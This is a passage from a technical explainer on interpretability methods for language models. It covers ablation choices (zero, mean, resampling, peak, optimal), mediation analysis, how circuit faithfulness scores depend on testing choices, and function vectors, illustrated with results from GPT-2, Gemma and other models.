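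They also computed a separate mean for each of their 15 sentence templates. The tenth token may be a verb in one template and a name in another, so a mean over all templates would mix the two. With one mean per template, ablation leaves the grammatical information in place.

| Average taken over | Which name it is | That a name repeats | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task sentences, one template | Removed | Kept | Kept |
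| Changed names, one template | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Changed names, all templates | Removed | Removed | Blurred |
| General text | Removed | Mostly removed | Mostly removed |
| No average (zero ablation) | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The choice between the first two rows matters in principle, but Li and Janson found little difference in a related comparison. They ablated each head and MLP in GPT-2 small separately, using means from the original sentences and then means from sentences with changed names. The average loss gap was 0.0405 with the original sentences and 0.0412 with the changed names. However, both sets of means combined all the templates, and mixing up the grammar may have done so much damage that the repeated name hardly mattered.

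When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads in this circuit together, the score difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because heads that don't normally copy the name to the output started doing so. Wang and colleagues suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network.

### What all Python prompts share

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* applies mean ablation to a task in which the model predicts the output of Python code. The prompt defines a dictionary of names and ages and then looks up a name, as in age["Bob"]. The correct output is Bob's age if the dictionary contains Bob, and an error message starting with "Traceback" if it doesn't.

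The experiment uses sparse autoencoders at four depths in the residual stream to search for a circuit, a small set of features that can do the task when every other feature is set to its mean value for that token position. All the prompts are Python code, so features that represent "this is Python" have about the same strength across them. Mean ablation leaves these features in place, so the circuit doesn't need to include them. Zero ablation would switch them off, so the circuit would have to include them and every other constant feature the task requires.

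The remaining circuit mostly reflected the difference between a successful lookup and a failed one. The model relied heavily on features that respond to repeated tokens, which suggested fooling it with a dictionary that has ages as keys and names as values. Looking up "Ethan" in this dictionary should cause an error, but the name still appears twice. The model gave a probability of 66% to "1", the first digit of an age, and only 8% to "Traceback".

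The successful prediction is good evidence that mean ablation had isolated something the model uses. But the circuits are small partly because of mean ablation. One needed fewer than 20 features to retain 95% of the model's performance, and those were enough only because the averages supplied everything the prompts had in common. A circuit that had to run Python without those averages would be much larger.

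### One mean per position or one for all

A component has an output at every token position, so a researcher can compute a separate mean for each position or a single mean for all of them. Li and Janson used separate means, taken over 20,000 prompts, when they ablated single components. Separate means cause a problem when prompts differ in length. If only one prompt reaches the twentieth token, the mean at that position is that prompt's own activation, and ablation leaves it unchanged. To avoid this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They did not ablate the first position because it contains the same padding token in every prompt.

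Using a separate mean for each position preserves any pattern that depends only on position. Suppose a head outputs 10 at the last of ten tokens and 0 at the other nine, in every prompt. Separate means reproduce this pattern, so ablation has no effect. A single mean over all positions is 1, so the last token gets a tenth of its usual signal and the other nine get a signal they never normally receive. This ablation causes a loss, even though the head's output was the same in every prompt.

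Whether that loss should count depends on what the researcher wants to know. With a fixed template, position is a proxy for grammar, so using a separate mean for each position holds the grammar constant. In ordinary text the tenth token could be anything, so separate means preserve little. Li and Janson argue that interpretability will have to move from templates to ordinary text, and that ablation methods should therefore not depend on position. In their work on circuits, they trained one constant per component for all positions, and it still gave much lower losses than separate means did.

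### Damage from an unnatural value

In the yes-or-no example, zero ablation and mean ablation removed the same information about the prompt, but the loss was 4.63 with zero ablation and 0.33 with mean ablation. The extra loss must come from the replacement value. Li and Janson call the removal of information "deletion" and the additional damage "spoofing". Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, as when resampling replaces a 6 with a 4. It can also give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training, which may produce incoherent results.

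Li and Janson illustrate the first kind with a model that distinguishes between two inputs with complete certainty. If the component loses its information, a sensible prediction gives each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69). If the component instead receives its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

To separate the two effects, they look for the replacement that does the least damage. Their proposition is that no total ablation can have a smaller loss gap than optimal ablation. For zero and the mean this follows from the definition, because both are constants and a* is the best constant. A resampled value changes from run to run, but it is independent of the prompt. Let g(a) be the loss gap from using a as a constant. Then

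Δ(resample) = average of g(a) over the resampled values ≥ g(a*) = Δ(optimal)

because an average can't be lower than the smallest possible value. Any loss above Δ(optimal) is therefore spoofing, since a* reveals nothing about the prompt either.

Li and Janson also point out that the mean is the best constant when L is squared error and the rest of the model is linear in the component's output, with coefficients that don't depend on that output. Real transformers meet these conditions only roughly, if at all. There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson started from the mean and improved it by gradient descent.

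They compared the methods on the indirect-object task, for all 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small. The method in the last row of the table replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This is not a total ablation, because the replacement still contains information about the rest of the sentence. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from the last-row method.

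| Method | Average loss gap | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss, median component | Rank correlation with changed-name copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over changed names | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Changed-name copy | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, a better constant avoided about two thirds of the loss from mean ablation. Over all components, the average loss fell by 91%, from 0.0405 to 0.0035, so the avoidable share must have been higher among the components with the largest losses. These are the ones a researcher would pick out as important. Optimal constants also did better than means when Li and Janson ablated many components at once, with a 62% lower loss for circuits of 1,000 connections between components.

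Optimal ablation has the lowest loss in this comparison by construction, so that result doesn't prove that it measures importance correctly. The rank correlation of 0.907 is better evidence, because nothing in the definition guarantees it. But the trained constant may trigger a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task, which would make the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson acknowledge this, but think it unlikely in complex tasks because keeping many unused mechanisms would waste a model's capacity.

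Like a mean, an optimal constant can contain anything that all the prompts share, so the loss may be low even if the model needed the component to recognise the task.

Another way to avoid spoofing is to train the model to accept a neutral value. If training often sets a component to zero, later layers can learn that zero means "no information". But Li and Janson point out that this training changes the model the researcher wanted to study, and encourages the model to spread each computation over many components, which makes it harder to interpret.

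### When another constant does better than the mean

Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They then disabled more and more of each network's feature maps, which are grids of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. Setting the feature maps to their means reduced accuracy significantly more than setting them to zero, so the team used zero for the rest of their experiments.

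The shape of the distribution may explain this. Their networks used neurons that set negative inputs to zero, so zero was a possible and perhaps very common output. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest. Its mean is 1, which it never outputs. If a later neuron responds to anything above 0.5, mean ablation activates that later neuron on every image, while zero ablation leaves it in its usual state. In the yes-or-no example, by contrast, the values clustered around 5 and zero was far outside their normal range.

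Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose peak ablation, which replaces each neuron's activation with its most common value. Here a "neuron" is one entry of an attention head's output before the head's final matrix is applied. To find the most common value, or peak, they sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and take the middle of the fullest bin. For the neuron above, the peak is 0.

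They tested the method on several models, including Mistral 7B from 2023, the older text model RoBERTa Large, and ViT, a transformer that classifies images. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was correct after they ablated a random half of its attention neurons.

| Replacement | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
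| Mean | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampled from random or generated input | 17.9–27.0% | 16.1–24.8% | 39.3% |

Peak ablation beat mean ablation by about 1.5 percentage points in the two text models, while in ViT the differences between using zero, the mean and the peak were within the noise. With 90% of the neurons ablated, mean ablation did better than peak ablation in RoBERTa, where accuracy was 11.2% with zero, 10.5% with the mean and 6.4% with the peak. The three constants perform similarly because most of these neurons have activations distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, so the mean and the peak are both almost equal to zero. The choice should matter more for the minority of neurons whose distributions have two peaks or a centre far from zero.

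These experiments measure overall damage, but the choice of constant can also change which component seems responsible for a behaviour. In 2026, a researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found a feature that fires when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. To find which attention head makes it fire, the researcher ablated heads in the same layer on 2,000 artificial sequences, each containing a repeated token.

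| Head | Change in the feature with zero ablation | Change with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 seemed to drive the feature under zero ablation, but the feature did not weaken when any of the tested heads was mean-ablated. The simplest interpretation is that the feature depends on head 3's average output, perhaps as a bias, but not on how that output varies between sequences. However, ablating head 6 reduced another feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30% with both methods.

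The experiment doesn't rule out a role for head 3 in detecting repetition, because the means came from the same sequences, all of which contained a repeat. An average over such sequences can preserve the signal for a repeat, as with the duplicate token heads in GPT-2. A signal that is always the same would survive completely if each position had its own mean, and would survive but be weakened if all positions shared one. A better test would use a mean over matched sequences without a repeat. The result also comes from one layer of one model, though the general pattern held when the researcher retrained the autoencoder twice.

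### Whether resampling is better

Many researchers prefer resampling, which replaces a component's activation with one from another input, to using any constant. *Causal scrubbing* (2022), which presents a method for testing explanations of a model's behaviour, objects that zero and mean ablation give the model activations unlike those it normally receives, with no principle governing how they differ. For example, the mean of two clusters may be far from every real activation. A resampled activation is always one the component has produced. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of model components, of which six used activations from other inputs and only one, by Wang and colleagues, used means.

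A realistic activation can still be misleading. Suppose we replace a name mover head's output with its output from a sentence where it copied "Nora". The head then pushes the model towards "Nora", a specific wrong answer, instead of leaving it undecided. A mean over many sentences contains a little of each name and doesn't strongly favour any of them. This is why resampling had more than twice the loss of the mean in the yes-or-no example, even though resampling uses normal values, 4 or 6, and the mean, 5, never occurs.

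Averaging the model's predictions over many resampled values avoids this bias. In the same example, half the runs give "yes" a probability of 0.88 and half give it 0.12, so the averaged prediction is 0.50. Its loss is 0.33, the same as with the mean. Li and Janson's figure for resampling is higher because they measure the loss of each run before averaging. Averaging predictions uses only real activations but needs one run for every resampled value. Mean ablation needs only one run, so it can approximate the averaged prediction with less compute, and the error is the Jensen gap.

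Resampling also works badly when the two prompts don't line up token by token. Li and Janson found relatively low resampling losses on a task about dates, where all prompts shared one template, and much higher losses on the indirect-object task, where the templates differed. Adding just the word "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every token after "is" by one position, so "city" in the original prompt receives the activation for "a" in the longer one.

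Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing the other prompt deliberately, not at random. They call mean ablation only "slightly more principled" than zero ablation, and prefer patching because it lets a researcher change one property and hold the rest constant. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", activations from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark but keep the language and the type of question, while activations from an Italian translation change the language and keep the landmark. The changed-name copy in Li and Janson's comparison works the same way.

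Using activations from a matched prompt gives more control than using an average, but only if a suitable prompt exists. Li and Janson note that one is hard to construct for broad behaviours such as mathematical calculation or correct grammar. A matched prompt also doesn't remove the problem of spoofing, because it inserts specific wrong information. In their comparison, the changed-name copy had an average loss gap of 0.0296, more than eight times that of the optimal constant, even though its replacements retained information about the original sentence.

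## Averaged effects: mediation analysis and circuits

Researchers often rank a model's components by their average indirect effect over a dataset. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought this procedure from causal statistics to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), where they used it to study gender bias in GPT-2.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches acts on the disease too. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

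One of Vig and colleagues' prompts was "The nurse said that". They measured bias by the ratio

y = P(he) / P(she)

In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, and y to 13.1. Let y(p, q) be the ratio when the model runs on the prompt with word p while the mediator has its value from the prompt with word q. The three effects are

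total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1
direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1
indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

The total effect here is about 93. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving one neuron its "man" value doubles the ratio on either prompt. Its indirect effect is 0.28/0.14 − 1 = 1, and the direct effect is 6.55/0.14 − 1, or about 46. Their sum is about 47, half of the total effect, because the two influences multiply instead of adding.

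For small changes the difference hardly matters. If one influence raises the ratio by 10% and another by 14%, the total effect is 25% and the sum is 24%. Vig and colleagues tested neurons on short sentences about professions, where the average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112. They tested attention heads on more complicated sentences, where it was 0.25. This difference in size may explain why the effects of single heads nearly added up to the effect of patching all the heads together, while the effects of single neurons added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 for all neurons together.

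Vig and colleagues concluded that heads work mostly independently while neurons amplify one another. Their choice of a ratio as the measure could account for much of the apparent amplification. If ten neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.6 and didn't interact in any other way, their separate effects would add up to 6, but their joint effect would be 109. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures, one of which uses logarithms.

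Their averages also combined very different prompts. The figure of 112 combines an average of 129 for professions stereotyped as one gender with an average of 15 for those stereotyped as the other. For the main tests on heads, they dropped every sentence with a negative total effect, then the weakest quarter of the rest. This left 87 of 160 sentences, so about 44 must have had negative effects. With all 160 included, the average total effect in GPT-2 small was 0.12 instead of 0.25.

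In a drug trial, researchers can't observe how the same patient would have done both with and without the drug, so they have to rely on averages. Vig and colleagues point out that language models don't have this problem, because researchers can run a model on the same sentence under any intervention. They can therefore measure the effect on each prompt before averaging.

### Three procedures with similar names

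Papers use "average indirect effect" for different procedures, which can give different results. As before, M(x; a) is the model's output on prompt x with a component set to a, and ā is the component's mean activation. A(x′) is the component's activation on the partner prompt x′.

| Procedure | Score |
|---|---|
| Patch each prompt with its partner's activation | Average over x of M(x; A(x′)) − M(x) |
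| Patch every prompt with the mean activation | Average over x of M(x; ā) − M(x) |
| Patch with each task's mean, then average over tasks | Average over tasks of the score above |

Suppose a head outputs +2 when the right answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no", with equally many prompts of each kind. Later layers use this number to favour the right answer. On corrupted versions of the prompts, the head outputs 0. If we patch each corrupted prompt with the activation from its intact version, the right answer's score rises by 2 every time, so the average effect is 2. If we instead patch in the mean activation over all intact prompts, which is 0, the average effect is 0. Vig and colleagues averaged the effects of individual patches, whereas Todd and colleagues averaged the activations before patching.

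Averaging over tasks can change the ranking again. A head that raises the probability of the right answer by 0.30 on one task and has no effect on nine others averages 0.03, so it ranks below a head that raises it by 0.04 on all ten. Averaging over tasks is reasonable when looking for heads that support in-context learning in general, as Yin and Steinhardt were, but it is a poor way to find the heads that a particular task depends on.

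### Effects that cancel and heads that back each other up

Four invented heads illustrate how little the mean reveals. Each effect is the amount that the head adds to the right answer's score.

| Effect on individual prompts | Mean | Mean size, ignoring sign | Standard deviation | Prompts affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 on half, −2 on half | 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 0 on all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| +0.2 on all | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 100% |
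| +4 on 5%, 0 on the rest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 5% |

The first and second heads have the same mean effect, as do the third and fourth, so a study should also report the spread of the effects and the share of prompts that moved in each direction. Almost any intervention changes the output slightly, so counting the affected prompts requires a threshold, ideally fixed in advance. A histogram shows both the spread and the shares. If the sign of an effect depends on something visible in the prompt, such as the order of two names, averaging each group separately recovers the +2 and the −2.

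Looking at individual prompts doesn't reveal backup heads. Suppose either of two heads can add 3 to the right answer's score, and having both adds nothing more. Ablating one head has no effect on any prompt, so the mean effect and its spread across prompts are both zero. Wang and colleagues saw nearly this pattern when they ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small.

Mediation has the opposite blind spot. In this table, "restore" means patching a head's normal output into a run where neither head works.

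| How the heads combine | Ablate one | Ablate both | Restore one | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| Both are needed | −3 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Ablating one head at a time misses heads that can replace each other, and restoring one head at a time misses heads that only work together. Running both tests detects both kinds of pair but can still miss larger groups. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 interventions per prompt, not counting groups of three.

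As a shortcut, Vig and colleagues built up a group of heads one at a time, always adding the head that most increased the group's indirect effect. Patching ten heads was enough to match the effect of patching all 144. Many heads reduced the effect, so some contributions cancelled out in the full set, and the match doesn't mean that the other 134 heads had no effect.

### How far a faithfulness score depends on the test

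A circuit's faithfulness score is also an average effect. For the indirect-object task, researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit and calculate

faithfulness = 100% × (score of right name − score of wrong name, circuit alone) / (the same difference, full model)

Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their circuit in GPT-2 small. In 2024, Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable methods and got substantially different scores. They identified six choices that a researcher has to make:

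- the units of the circuit, such as heads, neurons or sparse autoencoder features
- whether to ablate a whole component (a node), one connection between two components (an edge) or a complete path from input to output
- the replacement value
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at particular ones
- whether to damage a working run or restore a broken one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

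No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

Ablating edges instead of nodes changed the scores considerably. Ablating a node removes its output for every later component, while ablating an edge removes it for only one. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which left many edges outside the circuit intact. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, at the token positions specified in the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Scores fell when they ablated at every position, and were lower with resampling than with means, although for edges that difference was not statistically significant. Scores rose as the mean included more prompts, perhaps because a mean over only a few prompts is still skewed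 towards particular names.

The order of averaging and dividing also affects the result. Suppose the full model's score differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging the differences first gives 2.25/2.25, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and switching the order raised their circuit's score substantially.

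The example also shows how a circuit can score 100% on average without scoring close to 100% on either sentence. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread for the real circuit, with some scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. We can learn little about the circuit from the most extreme scores, since dividing a circuit difference of 2 by a full-model difference of 0.01 already gives 20,000%. But even the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, which a few tiny denominators can't explain.

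Two other circuits were similarly sensitive. One completes the description of a Python function in a small model with four attention layers. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, this circuit did much better under mean ablation than under resampling. Its scores dropped when they kept only the token positions its discoverers had specified, so the model was probably doing important computation at other positions.

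The other circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy fell to 0% under resampling, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. Guessing would give 33%, roughly the model's accuracy when all its activations were replaced with means. The original researchers were only trying to find where the model recalls the sport, not a circuit that could do the whole task, so this result doesn't refute their finding.

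Miller and colleagues checked whether there is a single correct circuit in tiny transformers compiled from written programs, whose inner workings are known exactly. One program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x, and one edge in its model carries only token positions. As with the features that represent Python code, this information is the same in every input, so the edge is needed under zero ablation but not under resampling. Earlier work had judged search methods based on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. With matching ablations, all three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

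A faithfulness score is therefore informative only when reported with the method that produced it. Researchers can still use it to compare two circuits tested under identical conditions.

### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

A faithful circuit may still contain different parts on different prompts, or parts that every task needs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for both in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 families, each with two to four billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions.

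Patching each of a model's roughly 300,000 neurons separately would take too long, so they used approximations based on gradients. The simplest version multiplies the change in an activation between two prompts by the sensitivity of the output to that activation. For example, if a neuron's activation changes by 0.5 and the output rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.1. One of their methods, integrated gradients, averages the sensitivity at five points between the two prompts. The other, relevance patching, uses modified rules to trace the output back through the layers.

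For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of units as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit contained every unit that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. They then ablated it on 200 new prompts and measured three things:

- Reuse is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's circuit instead of a random set of similar units, as a fraction of normal accuracy.
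- The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse, median | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
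| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts but barely specific to a task. Circuits made of neurons were task-specific, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit recurred across prompts. Ablating these recurring neurons still reduced accuracy more than ablating random neurons did, by about half of the model's normal accuracy.

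The mean-ablation check used averages over corrupted prompts from the tested task, computed separately for each token position. For heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 with both integrated gradients and relevance patching. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with integrated gradients and 0.80 with relevance patching. The contrast between large and small units therefore doesn't depend on zero being an unnatural value.

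This result may depend on treating a whole MLP block as one unit. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits that integrated gradients found for addition prompts contained an average of 23.7 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and almost no attention heads. Removing nearly every MLP block should damage any task, and it probably leaves too few blocks to form a matching random set. Relevance patching selected more heads in the Gemma models and gave specificity gaps of about 13 points there, but the gaps in the other models were close to zero. The two methods also selected different units for the same task. Their circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23, measured as shared units divided by all units in either circuit, while integrated gradients circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

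The indirect-object task was an exception among the neuron circuits, because ablating its recurring neurons didn't reduce accuracy. Li and Subramani studied the task more closely in Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoder features. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, whereas ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary between prompts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each prompt's own set was larger, at roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features. But if their interpretation is right, a circuit built only from the recurring features leaves out the ones that select the name.

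### Whether a task has one circuit

Most automatic methods average each edge's score over all prompts and keep the edges with the highest averages. Many also sum over token positions first, so an edge with a score of +100 at one position and −95 at another gets a total of 5, although it matters at both. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much this changes the circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. When they summed scores across positions with their signs, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed from those they got by ignoring the signs. Repeating one method on different samples of prompts changed only 3.9%. Summing can also favour edges with small effects at many positions over an edge with one large effect.

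Their alternative scores each position separately. For prompts of varying length, a language model first divides the text into spans with labels such as "subject" or "start year", and the method averages over spans with the same label. On a task where GPT-2 small has to produce a later year than the one in the prompt, the new circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the old ones and were about as faithful. Some of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each of its edges at every token.

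Keeping positions separate still assumes that all the prompts use the same mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption in Llama 3.1 8B by mixing addition prompts with prompts about which object is in which box. On their scale, 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with everything ablated.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
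|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Averaging over the mixture combined two mechanisms into a circuit that looks like a single mechanism for both tasks. Of its edges, 15% otherwise appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 28% in both. The faithfulness score did not reveal that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

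Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of names, and tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Across three models, both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 of the 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a circuit for finding the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 on finding the eighth.

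These figures also give some support to task-level circuits. In 129 of the 136 pairs, at least one variant's circuit worked on the other variant. A transfer in only one direction may mean that the more general circuit contains the simpler one, as a circuit for adding three numbers might contain one for adding two. On the task of continuing a repeated sequence, the circuits in every pair transferred in both directions.

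Two circuits can have different edges and still do the same thing, so a failure to transfer between prompts is stronger evidence of different mechanisms than a difference in edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) includes a test on six models trained to solve a task in two known ways. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from earlier in the text or use a table it had memorised. Circuits from different samples of prompts with the same cue had an overlap of 0.79, yet they worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Transfer fell only between prompts with different cues.

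One can also avoid averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method uses a single run of the model to identify which earlier components caused each attention head to attend where it did. They applied it to many indirect-object sentences and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly according to whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia 160M, they formed smaller groups that depended on the wording.

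The same name mover head took part in both of GPT-2's groups, but it received very different signals in each, with negative cosine similarity. When the right name came second, four heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the circuit relied on more general cues about parallel structure. These details are tentative because a language model wrote the descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that passed a statistical test of fit. Still, the split by name order agrees with Miller and colleagues' finding that Wang and colleagues' circuit was consistently more faithful when the right name came second. Averaging over both orders would correctly show that the head is important but obscure the fact that it receives different signals in each.

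A task can use the same heads across prompts even when the signals differ. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that describe it in an instruction. For tasks such as antonyms and naming capitals, both kinds of prompt used some of the same heads, and these heads produced the same outputs. Similar tasks shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks such as translation often used different ones. The heads were therefore both consistent and fairly specific, which Li and Subramani rarely found when they counted whole MLP blocks along with the heads.

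A researcher who wants a task-level circuit can therefore start by checking whether the prompts should be averaged together. Rai and colleagues propose clustering the prompts by their edge scores before averaging, then finding one circuit per cluster. In the seven pairs of task variants where neither variant's circuit had transferred to the other, the clusters largely separated the two variants. The new circuits clearly covered different variants in four of these pairs, compared with two when the prompts were grouped at random. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

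## Function vectors: when an average carries a task

Averaging activations over prompts can merge different mechanisms, but it can also produce a single vector that makes a model do a task without any examples. Todd and colleagues called these function vectors. In GPT-J, a function vector built from the outputs of ten attention heads produced the right antonym 48.2% of the time, compared with 24.3% for the average residual stream.

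### Building the vector

For antonyms in GPT-J, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on few-shot antonym prompts that it completes correctly, and average the output of each of its 448 heads at the final colon.
2. Measure each head's indirect effect by patching its average into antonym prompts with shuffled answers.
3. Repeat this for the other tasks, average each head's effects over all of them, and keep the ten heads with the highest averages.
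4. Add up these ten heads' average outputs on antonym prompts: v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀.
5. Add v to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, such as "good:", about a third of the way through the layers.

The same ten heads serve every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. A ranking over many tasks can miss heads that matter for just one, which may be why Da Silva and colleagues needed so many heads for naming capitals in Mistral 7B. But *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) reports that using too few heads left out information about the relation, while using too many brought in unrelated activity.

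The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

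These figures count only the queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten proper examples, so the vector recovers 57.5% of those correct answers in GPT-J. The average residual stream recovered 9.5% without examples. In GPT-J, the vector reached 83.2% on capital cities but only 19.7% on past tenses.

The vector also worked outside the colon format. Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to sentences such as 'The word "x" means', at the last token and at each token the model then generated. The right antonym appeared in 55.2% of the continuations, compared with 1.5% without the vector. The French vector sometimes made GPT-J translate the rest of the sentence too.

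Researchers have since used the same procedure on newer models. *AlgoTrace* (2025), for example, extracts vectors for graph operations from Phi-4 and from Llama 3 and Qwen models, using 20 to 45 heads.

### Why the rule survives averaging

In a set of antonym prompts, the example words and the query change while the rule stays the same. Suppose a head reads the example answers, and the value it copies from each one is r + u. The vector r has length 1 and marks the word as the opposite of the one before it. The vector u has length 3 and represents the particular word. If the head puts weights of 0.45 and 0.40 on "cold" and "slow", its output contains

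0.85·r + 0.45·u(cold) + 0.40·u(slow)

If these vectors are all at right angles, the squared length of the rule is 0.72 and that of the words is 3.26, so the rule accounts for 18% of the total. Averaging over 100 prompts with different words leaves the rule unchanged and divides the expected squared length of the words by 100, which raises the rule's share to 96%.

Averaging also loses little useful information in these heads because they attend mainly to the example answers rather than the query, and the new prompt supplies its own query.

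Averaging cancels the individual words completely only if their vectors average to zero, and the answers to a task are rarely a random sample of the vocabulary. Todd and colleagues converted the function vectors directly into word scores. The top words for the capitals task were "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", so the average had kept information about the kind of answer the task requires. The top words for the antonym task were "lesser", "counterpart" and "wrong", which suggest opposition in general.

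To test whether this vocabulary was all that mattered, they built new vectors that matched the originals only in the scores of the top 100 words. For capitals, accuracy fell from 83.2% with the original vector to 58.1% with the new one. Once the model favours city names, "Italy" in the prompt may often be enough to select Rome. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%, so the original vector must contain something else that the model needs.

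Subtracting one function vector from another can remove the parts they share, as with differences in means. Todd and colleagues took three tasks on lists of countries, which were to copy the first item, to copy the last item and to name the capital of the first item. They then computed

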